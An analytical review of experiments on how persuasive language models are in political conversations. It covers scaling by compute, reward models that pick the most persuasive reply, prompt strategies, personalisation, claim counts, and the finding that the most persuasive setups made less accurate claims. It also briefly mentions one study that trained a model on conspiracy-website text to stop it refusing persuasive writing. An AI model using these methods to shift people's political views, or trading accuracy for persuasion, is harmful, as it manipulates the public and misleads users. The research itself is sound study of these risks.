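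Drop-out rates also differed between groups. In Study 1, 10.6% of the people who talked to the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, left early, compared with 3.1% of the control group. In Study 2, 4.9% of those who talked to GPT-4.5 dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Statistical tests showed that differences this large between models were very unlikely to be due to chance.

To deal with the problem, Hackenburg and colleagues filled in a second rating for each person who left, equal to that person's first, as if the conversation had changed nothing. They then repeated every analysis. GPT-4.5's effect in Study 2 fell from 11.4 points to 11.0, and none of the main conclusions changed.

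The objection to the design with the most complete answer is that the people who left may have moved against the policy instead of staying put. If all of the 4.9% who left GPT-4.5 had moved 20 points against it, the average would fall by a further 0.049 × 20 ≈ 1 point, and the effect would still be about 10 points. In Study 3, 3.6% of people left when the model had personal data about them and 3.0% left when it did not. Under the same assumption, that gap would change the difference between the two groups by only about 0.1 points.

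### Transcripts that outsiders cannot read

The researchers registered their plans before each study and published the prompts, the list of issues, the analysis code and aggregated data. They did not publish the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite participants' privacy as the reason and refer readers to the project's web page for current information about access.

Privacy is a serious reason not to publish the conversations. People explained in their own words what they thought about immigration, benefits or mental health care, and such text can identify someone even without a name. Publication would also carry a risk that the researchers do not mention. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train the model that picks the most persuasive reply, so a public archive would give anyone the material to build a similar system.

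Still, the lack of access to the conversations considerably limits what other researchers can check. They can check the arithmetic that leads from the aggregated data to the published effects, but not the steps that turned conversations into data. GPT-4o counted the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and a version of it with web search rated the claims' accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers compared their own judgements with the software's on 198 messages, all from the second conversation of Study 1. Nobody outside the project can extend that check to GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, or find out whether the more persuasive conversations were also more flattering or more confident in tone.

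Running the experiment again would only partly solve this. Anyone can reuse the prompts and download the open models, but companies revise and withdraw their commercial ones. Study 3 tested two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart under the same name, and they differed by about 3 points. Once a company retires a version, the transcripts are the only detailed record of how it argued. Publishing only the model's half of each conversation would still reveal some of what the person said, because a model that answers objections tends to repeat them. It would be safer to let approved researchers analyse the full transcripts on a secure system without taking copies away.

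## What model size and post-training added in conversation

In the 2024 experiment on written messages, larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank as size increased. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in conversations with 17 models that had not been specially trained to persuade. They then trained some of the models to persuade and compared the gain from that training with the gain from size.

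### Measuring size by training compute

The 2024 experiment ranked models by their number of parameters. The conversation studies ranked them by training compute, which also depends on how much text a model learned from. It is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (the fragments of text). The 6 consists of about two operations when a parameter helps to make a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

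6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

The choice of measure matters because models with the same number of parameters can differ a lot in training compute. Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B have almost the same number of parameters, but Llama3-70B was trained on five times as much text. It moved opinion by 8.0 points, compared with 6.3 for Qwen1.5-72B.

### The gain from ten times the compute

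Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59-point larger persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the freely available models that the researchers had post-trained on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The second estimate is cleaner because the first mixes models with very different post-training.

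If C is the training compute, the fitted line for these models in Study 1 is

effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(C / 10²¹).

For Llama3-8B, C / 10²¹ is 720 and its logarithm is 2.86, so the line predicts an effect of 5.7 points. The measured effect was 5.2. For Llama3-405B, which used about fifty times as much compute, the line predicts 8.8 points and the measured effect was 8.7.

The gains may shrink among the largest models. For each tenfold increase in compute, the effect rose by about 3.1 points between the smallest model and Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 1.4 points between Qwen1.5-7B and Llama3-405B. A flexible curve predicted models left out of the fit a little better than a straight line did, but not by enough for Hackenburg and colleagues to prefer it. If the flattening is real, the straight line overestimates the effect of models larger than any they tested.

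Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of only 0.32 points. The interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85, so this result is consistent both with no benefit from size and with the same benefit as in the other models.

The 0.32 is hard to interpret because model size and post-training vary together, and the data cannot separate their effects. Grok-3 probably took about twelve times the compute of GPT-4o, but xAI and OpenAI also post-trained their models differently, and neither company discloses how. If OpenAI's methods suited persuasion better, they would hide an advantage that Grok-3 gained from its size.

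The sizes are also estimates. For most of the closed models, the researchers took them from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders said. Their main table lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but a table in the supplement lists it at 1.5 × 10²⁶, about four times as many. On the fitted line for all models, a fourfold difference corresponds to about 1 point of persuasion. Random errors in the estimated sizes also tend to flatten a fitted line, so they may partly explain the low figure.

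### Same size, different post-training

Study 3 included two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed were the same size. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76, a difference of 3.14, but Hackenburg and colleagues report a head-to-head difference of 3.50 points (2.91 to 4.09).

The 3.50-point gap is larger than the difference between 8.62 and 11.76 because it also includes the half of the conversations in which the researchers' own reward model, described below, chose GPT-4o's replies. The 8.62 and 11.76 come only from GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it. The reward model helped the newer version more than the older one, so the gap in those conversations was 3.85 points. Without the reward model, a direct comparison gives 3.15 points (2.32 to 3.99), which is the better measure of what OpenAI had changed.

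A 3-point gap between versions less than eight months apart is large, since ten times the compute adds less than 2 points. But OpenAI does not publish the size of either version. If the newer one had also been trained on more text, some of the gap would be due to the extra compute.

Study 1 contains a similar pair whose size is public. It tested Qwen1.5-72B both with the researchers' basic post-training and in the chat version released by its developer, Alibaba. Both versions were built from the same parameters and training text. The researchers' version moved opinion by 6.3 points and Alibaba's by 8.7, a difference of 2.4 points with a margin of error of roughly ±1.6. This difference shows what a company's full post-training adds to a bare minimum, but it still supports the GPT-4o result without any guess about size.

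### Training a model to persuade

In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two post-training methods aimed at political persuasion. OpenAI and Alibaba presumably had other aims when they post-trained their own models.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen conversations. The researchers started with the conversations from Study 1 and dropped those from the six weakest models, which persuaded less on average than a single written message from GPT-4o. For each remaining conversation, they predicted the participant's final rating from the first rating, the issue, and traits such as age, party and trust in AI. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the actual rating exceeded the prediction by the most. A conversation would count as a success if, for example, they predicted a final rating of 50 and the participant gave 70. This gave them 9,270 conversations for training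 and about 1,000 for testing.

The other method adds a reward model, which scores possible replies and leaves the persuader unchanged. The researchers made one by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from Study 1. They cut each conversation off at every turn and trained the reward model to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole one would be. In the experiment, the persuader drafted 12 replies at each turn (20 in Study 3), the reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

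As an invented example with three drafts instead of 12, suppose a participant opposes the net zero policy and writes that heating bills are already too high.

| Draft reply | Predicted change in the final rating |
|---|---|
| Sympathises, and asks how much the bills have risen | +3 |
| Blames the price of gas for most of the rise, and gives a figure | +6 |
| Argues that people owe a cleaner climate to their children | +1 |

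The participant answers the reply about gas prices. The persuader then drafts new replies, and the reward model scores them, taking the whole exchange into account. A different participant, or the same one two turns later, might get the sympathetic reply.

The gain from picking the best draft depends on how much the drafts differ. If their predicted effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 points above a typical draft, and the best of 20 will be 1.9 points above. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the advantage drops to between 0.3 and 0.4 points. In either case, the real gain will be smaller than predicted because the reward model makes mistakes.

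### The reward model worked and fine-tuning did not

Study 2 applied each method, both together, and neither to a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Neither | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75). It also made the models' claims slightly less accurate. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant.

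Fine-tuning may have failed because the change in one person's rating doesn't reliably measure the quality of an argument. Ratings change for many reasons, including a careless first answer, so many of the 9,270 successes were probably ordinary conversations with receptive people, and a model that imitates them learns to argue in an ordinary way. The reward model learned from equally noisy ratings, but its examples included the failures, so it could learn what distinguished them from the successes.

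The reward model did much less for the companies' own models. It made no difference in Study 2 (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in Study 3. The average, weighted towards the more precise study, was 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the reason is that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also regard their results as a lower limit on what a reward model can add, because all the drafts in a conversation followed the same instructions. A reward model that could also choose between, say, a story and a set of statistics might do better.

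Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues. Versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote most of the texts. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the stronger of two arguments for the same claim, added only 0.03.

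This result is weak evidence against the 2025 one. In the 2025 work, a reward model picked among drafts during a live conversation, whereas the further stage here changed the model itself and participants had no conversation. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.2 standard deviations, so a modest benefit from the further stage is quite possible. The benefit of fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained the model on pages from conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasive text, and some of the later gain may be recovery from that training. GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones in their experiment, although far larger experiments have found clear effects from GPT-4's messages.

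### Where the 51% comes from

According to the abstract in *Science*, post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". That figure comes from one model, Llama3.1-8B, which went from 5.93 points to 8.97 with the reward model (8.97 / 5.93 ≈ 1.51). This 3-point gain looks especially large as a percentage because the starting point was low. The same calculation gives a gain of 28% for Llama3.1-405B and an average of about 6% for the companies' models (0.63 points on a base of 9.8).

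The University of Oxford's press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) attributes the 51% to "supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling", but fine-tuning did not contribute to it. In the release, Hackenburg also says that fine-tuning can make tiny, publicly downloadable models as persuasive as companies' huge proprietary ones.

With the reward model, Llama3.1-8B matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 8.6 points in the same study. Llama3.1-8B can run on a good laptop, but the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o running on OpenAI's servers, and it had to score 12 drafts every time a participant wrote something. The system therefore relied on a large proprietary model that its owner could withdraw.

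Someone with few resources might train a small reward model instead. This could work, since judging a reply may be easier than writing one, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test it. Training the model would also require tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions were measured before and after, which cost money to collect. The newest models of the time were still much more persuasive than the improved Llama3.1-8B, with effects of 11.4 points for GPT-4.5 in Study 2 and 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o in Study 3.

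*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was rewarded during training when it persuaded another language model. It became more persuasive, even against kinds of model it had not practised on, but remained clearly weaker than the leading large models. All the listeners were language models, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to people.

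### Does post-training matter more than size?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasiveness will more likely come from post-training than from bigger models. They extrapolate the trend across all models and predict that a model with ten times the compute of the leading ones would gain 1.59 points, and one with a hundred times the compute would gain 3.19. The two versions of GPT-4o differ by 3.50 points, more than either predicted gain.

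The comparison with a hundredfold increase in compute is too close to support much. The 3.50-point gap includes the effect of the reward model, and without it the gap is 3.15 points, practically the same as the 3.19 points from the increase in compute. With the cleaner slope of 1.83, a hundredfold increase would add 3.66 points, more than either figure for the gap. The comparison with a tenfold increase is safer, because even the top of the cleaner slope's interval, 2.25 points, is just below the bottom of the interval for the GPT-4o gap. But the GPT-4o pair is also a favourable choice, because few updates to a model are likely to change its persuasiveness by so much.

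For the leading models, the argument depends heavily on one pair of models whose size is unknown. The researchers' persuasion training doesn't support it, since the reward model added only 0.63 points to the companies' models. According to the fitted line, multiplying compute by about two and a half would add as much.

The conclusion is better supported for small models, where no extrapolation is needed. In Study 2, going from Llama3.1-8B to Llama3.1-405B took fifty times the compute and added 1.7 points, while giving Llama3.1-8B the reward model added 3.0. But models of the same two sizes were 3.5 points apart in Study 1, so it is safer to say that the reward model added roughly as much as a fiftyfold increase in compute, and surely cost far less.

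Model size still mattered. With post-training held constant, the effect ran from 1.2 points for the smallest model to 8.7 for Llama3-405B, a wider range than any method of post-training produced. A developer can also apply the best post-training to the largest model.

Even if Hackenburg and colleagues are right that post-training matters more than model size, persuasive power could still concentrate in a few companies. OpenAI did not share the method behind the 3-point improvement in GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that companies with such techniques could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion.

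### Seven newer models

The newest models in the 2025 studies were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark of seven later models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They ran two experiments with Americans recruited through Prolific. The newest model they tested is now about a year old.

In August 2025, 12,988 people took part, and the models argued either for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In November, 6,157 people discussed the same two issues, but the model always argued against the participant's existing view. People in the control groups saw a non-political video or, because of a technical fault in August, a blank page.

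The effects below are increases in the percentage of people who took the model's side, so they are not comparable with points on the 0–100 scale in the British studies.

| Model | Tuition, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5) | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash, then 3) | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT (4.1, then 5) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
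| Grok 4 (both times) | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |

Claude ranked first each time, and Grok 4 ranked last or nearly last. Most models next to each other in the ranking are too close to tell apart, but those at the top and bottom do differ. In November, Claude's effect on the minimum wage issue was 16.7 points and Grok 4's was 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their evidence is thin. Grok 4 was the weakest persuader overall, even though xAI reported at its release in July 2025 that it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. The claim of an increase depends on a comparison with a separate, earlier experiment, in which Claude 3.5 did no better than campaign advertisements. Such comparisons are risky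 because the same model can get different results in different experiments. Grok 4 was the only model in both of the new experiments, and its effect on the tuition issue fell from 18.8 points in August to 12.0 in November, presumably because the participants and the direction of the argument had changed.

The benchmark also tested whether good instructions carry over from one model to another. Half of the conversations used a plain prompt to persuade. The other half used the information prompt, an instruction to rely on facts and evidence that had worked best in the British studies, in exactly the same words. On average it brought no benefit, but this average hides large differences between models. The November results were:

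| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The standard errors are mostly between 3 and 5 points, so the small differences could be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is more believable because GPT-4.1 also dropped, from 17.1 to 12.7, in the larger August experiment. Claude led on the average of the two prompts because this drop lowered GPT-5's average. With the better prompt for each model, the two were level at about 20 points, so a campaign that tested several prompts before choosing a model would have had no clear reason to prefer Claude.

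To find out why the prompts worked so differently, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 stood out for urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative or signing a petition. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging, but not in those with more named sources or numbers. The researchers warn that these are only correlations. A model may well suggest signing a petition because the person has already started to agree.

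## Which instructions worked, and why the number of claims mattered

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts in the three conversation studies, including the information prompt that Chen and colleagues later reused in their benchmark. The last column of the table gives each strategy's effect compared with the basic prompt, in percentage points, averaged over the studies. The margins of error are about ±0.45 points.

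| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Difference from basic |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts and research that the person is unlikely to know, cite studies and experts, and avoid emotional appeals | +2.29 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the six other named strategies and switch between them | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument, like a professional advocate, and rebut every objection | +1.26 |
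| Norms | Show that similar people and respected figures already agree | +0.04 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as you can | 0 |
| Storytelling | Open with an emotional story about one person and connect it to the wider issue | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's core values and show that the policy serves them | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions and reflect the answers back before offering any arguments | −1.53 |

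Conversations moved opinion by 10.60 points with the information prompt and 8.34 with the basic prompt, a relative gain of 27% from one paragraph of text. Based on the fitted line for all models, an equal gain from scaling would take nearly thirty times the training compute. The mega prompt contained the whole information strategy but let the model choose which strategy to use, and it moved opinion about 0.9 points less than the information prompt. A campaign would therefore have done better to specify the information strategy than to let the model choose.

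The information prompt ranked first in three of the four sets of conversations. In the other, the first conversation of Study 1, the debate prompt was slightly ahead (+1.97 against +1.41), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where field experiments with human canvassers have found lasting effects. In the chats it was the least persuasive instruction, although people seemed happy to talk. In the first conversation of Study 1, they sent an average of 7.7 messages to a model using deep canvassing and 6.7 to one using the information prompt. But the model made only 1.6 checkable claims on average when deep canvassing, compared with 8.9 under the information prompt. A model that uses its first few turns to ask questions has fewer left for arguing, and participants could leave after two turns.

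These results do not show that listening or storytelling fails in general. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance because people see it as less empathic. Storytelling was also at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so it had to invent the person.

The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations for each strategy, and the strategy in the prompt always got the highest average score. No human checked those grades, and the researchers advise against relying on them too heavily.

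### What personal data added

Tailoring brought no gain in the 2024 experiment on written messages, but GPT-4 had only a few demographic facts to work with. The conversation studies used richer data in three ways:

- **In the prompt (Study 1):** The model received the participant's first rating and written reasons for it.
- **In fine-tuning (Study 2):** The researchers trained models on conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine other items, such as age, party, trust in AI and the importance of the issue to them.
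- **In the reward model (Studies 2 and 3):** The reward model used the same kinds of data to choose among the persuader's draft replies.

In each study, a random half of the participants talked to an AI persuader that had no access to their personal data. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. Estimates for particular methods and types of model ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points. Putting personal data in the prompt made no difference in the first conversation of Study 1 but added 0.62 points in the second. The gains were largest when a reward model with access to the data chose replies for Llama models.

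The fear of personal targeting seems exaggerated, at least for this kind of data. A campaign would rarely have a paragraph from each voter explaining their view, and even that information increased persuasion much less than telling the model to use facts. The UK AI Security Institute also ranks personalisation below prompting and post-training. The half point gained from personalisation could still matter in a close contest if a campaign reached millions of people, and it would cost little to add.

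The small gain is also evidence about how people respond to arguments, because targeting helps only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose a campaign has one argument about cost and another about fairness. The cost argument moves half the public by 12 points and the other half by 4, and the fairness argument does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves people by an average of 8 points, while matching each person to the right one moves them by 12.

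If the two halves respond more alike, the cost argument might move the first half 9 points and the second 8, while the fairness argument moves them 7 and 9. Using the cost argument on everyone would then give an average of 8.5 points, and perfect matching would give 9. The measured gain of 0.43 points looks more like the 0.5-point gain in this second case, and Hackenburg and colleagues take it as support for theories in which people respond to the same message in much the same way.

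That inference is reasonable, but it assumes the models were good at matching arguments to people. The gain would also be small if people differ a lot but a model cannot tell from their data which argument suits them. The best evidence against this objection is the reward model, which learned from tens of thousands of real changes of opinion and still added less than a point with personal data.

The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of tailoring during the chat. Even a model that starts with no data gets a person's objections as soon as they reply. Under all eight prompts, participants in Study 1 sent slightly fewer messages when the model already had their reasons, perhaps because they had less to explain. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the effect of having the data in advance, and responding to the individual could have a larger effect.

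### How the researchers counted claims

Because the information prompt succeeded, the researchers asked whether facts also explained the other differences. GPT-4o read each of the persuaders' messages and listed every checkable claim, leaving out anything obvious or widely known. Here is an invented example: "I understand the worry about bills. Gas prices caused most of the recent rise, and Denmark gets about half its electricity from wind." This message contains two claims, both in the second sentence, because the expression of sympathy does not count.

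GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or 0.70 per message and about five per conversation. The papers call the number of claims in a conversation its "information density". The name is slightly misleading because the measure is a total, unadjusted for length.

GPT-4o's claim counts agreed with those of two professional fact-checkers about as well as the checkers' counts agreed with each other. On the 198 messages the checkers also read, GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 (0.84 to 0.90) with the average of theirs. The correlation was 0.93 with one checker and 0.69 with the other, compared with 0.78 between the two checkers.

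The sample probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. The researchers chose messages with claim counts spread evenly from 0 to 10, which makes them easier to rank than a random set, in which most messages would have no claims or one. All the messages also came from a single model.

As a check that did not depend on counting claims, the researchers used participants' agreement, from 0 to 100, with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Prompts that scored higher also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). However, participants gave this rating after the conversation, and those who had changed their minds may have inferred that they had learned something.

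### Thirty hundredths of a point per claim

Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average claim count and average final rating for each of the eight prompts in each of the four sets of conversations, then fitted a line through these 32 pairs of averages, allowing each set its own starting level. Each additional claim was associated with a final rating 0.30 points higher (0.23 to 0.38).

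They also estimated how much of the variation between experimental conditions the claim count could account for. A condition here is a particular combination of study, model, post-training, prompt and personalisation. The calculation had three steps:

1. A machine-learning method called a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the number of claims in each condition.
2. A regression used those predictions, together with people's first ratings, to predict their final ratings.
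3. The researchers compared the improvement in this regression with the improvement from a second random forest that predicted opinion change directly and so showed how much there was to explain.

In an invented example, first ratings alone explain 70% of the variance in final ratings, and adding the best prediction for each condition raises this to 71%. If adding predicted claim counts instead raises it to 70.44%, they account for 44% of the available improvement. The actual result was 44% across all conditions and 75% for the companies' models. These are shares of the differences between conditions, not of the differences between people in whether they change their minds.

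What happens when a model makes many more claims? In Study 3, the information prompt raised the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 9.4 claims per conversation to 27.8. That is 18.4 more, which at 0.30 points each would add 5.5 points. The actual gain was 3.5. The other models in the study also departed from the prediction:

| Model | Claims, other prompts | Claims, information prompt | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Effect with information prompt |
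|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 | 27.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims, but its 35 claims persuaded people no more than 9 claims from the newer GPT-4o, which had an effect of 11.8 points without the information prompt. Diminishing returns may explain some of the shortfall, since the thirtieth fact probably adds less than the fifth. In their 2026 work with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used the logarithm of the claim count, which assumes diminishing returns. But Grok-3 was also less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o at lower claim counts, so the models must differ in something besides the number of claims.

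The number of claims explains the gain from the reward model even less well. On the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this result as further evidence for the role of information, and claims and persuasion did rise together. But if the estimate of 0.30 points per claim is right, the reward model mostly learned to pick responses for something other than their number of claims.

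### Did the claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues call the claim count a "key mechanism", but they randomised prompts, not the number of claims. The experiment shows that the information prompt increased both persuasion and the number of claims, but it doesn't show that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. The same prompt also told the model to explain complex facts simply, use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case, any of which might have helped.

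Comparing all eight prompts gives some protection against being misled by an accidental feature of one prompt, because that feature is unlikely to vary with the number of claims across the rest. But with only eight prompts, the estimate is imprecise. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from almost nonexistent to nearly perfect. (In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) The interval for the 0.30 slope is much narrower, apparently because that calculation counts each prompt four times, once for each set of conversations.

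The norms prompt is the clearest exception. In Study 3 it produced 12.0 claims per conversation, almost as many as the mega prompt's 12.4, but people's final ratings were 2.8 points lower than with the mega prompt. They were also 0.9 points lower than with the basic prompt, which produced only 4.3 claims. The kind of claim evidently matters as well as the number. For example, a claim that 60% of people in your region support a policy can be checked, but it gives you little reason to think the policy would work.

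Length could also explain the result, since a message with ten facts usually has more words than a message with two. The number of words might matter, but the number of messages cannot be the explanation, because conversations with the information prompt had fewer messages than those with deep canvassing. In the 2026 contests between AI and people, Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model. Claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which makes length less likely to be the main cause. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to persuade more, so the pattern is not limited to AI. But people who know many facts about a policy may also be better at arguing in general.

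Perceived expertise is harder to rule out as an explanation. A persuader that cites many statistics and studies sounds knowledgeable, and a listener may defer to it without taking in any particular fact. Participants' ratings of how much they learned suggest that the content itself persuaded them, as does a later experiment in which limiting the AI's replies lowered ratings of its arguments and of learning but not of its other qualities. But participants rating their learning on a slider may not distinguish between being well informed and feeling well informed by an expert.

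Another possibility is that most claims do nothing and a single one changes the person's mind, so a persuader who knew the right claim would need only that one. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of changing a person's mind. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, with 9 claims, 76% with 28, and 91% with 46. Persuasion would rise with the number of claims and then level off, roughly as it did for the newer GPT-4o.

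The personalisation results count somewhat against this explanation. If each person had their own decisive argument, knowing their reasons in advance should have helped the model find it, but that knowledge helped very little. The explanation could still be right if the decisive argument is usually one that people have never heard, since their reasons wouldn't reveal it. That would also fit the information prompt's emphasis on new facts.

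A more direct test would randomise the claims. Researchers could give people equally long conversations about the same policy with 5, 10 or 20 claims, and fill the remaining space with restatement or general reasoning. They could also vary whether the claims concern the policy's effects or its popularity. Without such an experiment, the safest reading is that giving people relevant facts probably accounts for a good part of the differences between prompts, and that the figure of 0.30 points per claim summarises these studies but would be a poor guide to the effect of an extra fact in a new conversation.

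Newer models may supply more facts without being encouraged to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message in 1,500 conversations on 60 of the same policy positions, nearly three times the 2025 average. Its conversations were shorter, so the increase per conversation was smaller, from about 5 claims to 8.5. The researchers think the newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the 2025 average also includes very small models and prompts that discouraged early arguments.

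### Facts and political identity

The results bear on an old dispute about whether facts change political opinions. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people judge evidence partly by whether it suits their group and what they already believe. Someone whose friends and party oppose net zero would look for flaws in a study that supports it and accept a weak study that opposes it. If most people reason this way, a persuader should avoid arguing over facts and appeal to the listener's values, identity or feelings. Moral reframing, storytelling and deep canvassing are attempts to do this.

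The rival view is that people mostly learn from evidence, even when they dislike the conclusion it supports. The political scientist Alexander Coppock describes them as persuaded "in parallel", meaning that supporters and opponents who see the same information move in the same direction but still disagree with each other. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, as one would expect if new information was what persuaded them.

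The conversation studies support the second view. The instruction to use facts and avoid emotional appeals worked best, while two strategies designed around the listener's values and perspective did worse than no strategy. People who disagreed with a policy at the start still moved a long way towards it. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated reasoning, in which facts fail to persuade opponents or even harden their views.

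Motivated reasoning may still make people resist facts on some issues. It should be strongest on issues that define a person's political side, and a result averaged over 707 issues could hide that. Participants had probably not thought much about most of the policies, and no party leader was telling them what to believe. The comparison also mixed facts with psychological tactics, since the storytelling prompt called for relevant facts within the stories and the deep canvassing prompt allowed evidence after the participant had shared their views. People might also accept facts more readily from a chatbot than from a party canvasser.

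Later work also found that the information prompt's advantage does not always hold. The prompt produced no average gain with the newer models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, and it was not the most effective one when the institute measured petition signatures and donations instead of opinions.

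## Persuasiveness against accuracy

The information prompt, an instruction to fill conversations with facts, made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check all 466,769 claims from the three conversation studies, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But accuracy fell under the most persuasive prompt, and the most persuasive models were less accurate than some weaker ones.

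### How software scored the claims

The checker was a version of GPT-4o that can search the web. For each claim it looked for evidence, wrote a short justification with links to its sources, and gave a score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

The two professional fact-checkers who had checked the claim counts also scored the same 198 messages for accuracy. The average of their scores correlated with the software's at 0.84 (0.79 to 0.88). Individually, one checker's scores correlated with the software's at 0.84 and the other's at 0.69, while the two checkers' scores correlated with each other at 0.67. The software's scores therefore matched each checker's at least as closely as the checkers' scores matched each other.

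That correlation is better evidence for the software's ranking of claims than for its percentages. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A checker who scored every claim 15 points lower than the software would correlate with it perfectly but put many more claims below 50. The researchers also chose messages whose scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in ordinary conversations, where most claims score high. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models, so the professionals checked nothing from GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, which made more errors.

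The cut-off at 50 also obscures large differences in accuracy. If a persuader says that a policy saved the average family £400 a year when the true figure is £250, the software might score the claim at 55 for getting the direction right. The claim would then count as accurate, just as one scoring 100 would. By this measure, a persuader whose ten claims all score 55 is 100% accurate, while one with eight claims at 95 and two at 45 is 80% accurate, despite its average score of 85. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analyses with average scores.

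Neither measure detects when a persuader misleads by leaving out relevant facts. A persuader could argue for net zero by citing the falling price of wind power and omitting the cost of new power lines, and every claim could still score 100.

Accuracy also varied between studies for no obvious reason. GPT-4.5 was 70% accurate in Study 2 and 81% in Study 3, and the August 2024 GPT-4o went from 80% to 89%, although both studies used the same list of issues. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, so comparing models within a study is safer than relying on any single percentage. Within Study 2, GPT-4.5 was 13 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier, and about as accurate as the small Llama3.1-8B.

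### Where accuracy fell

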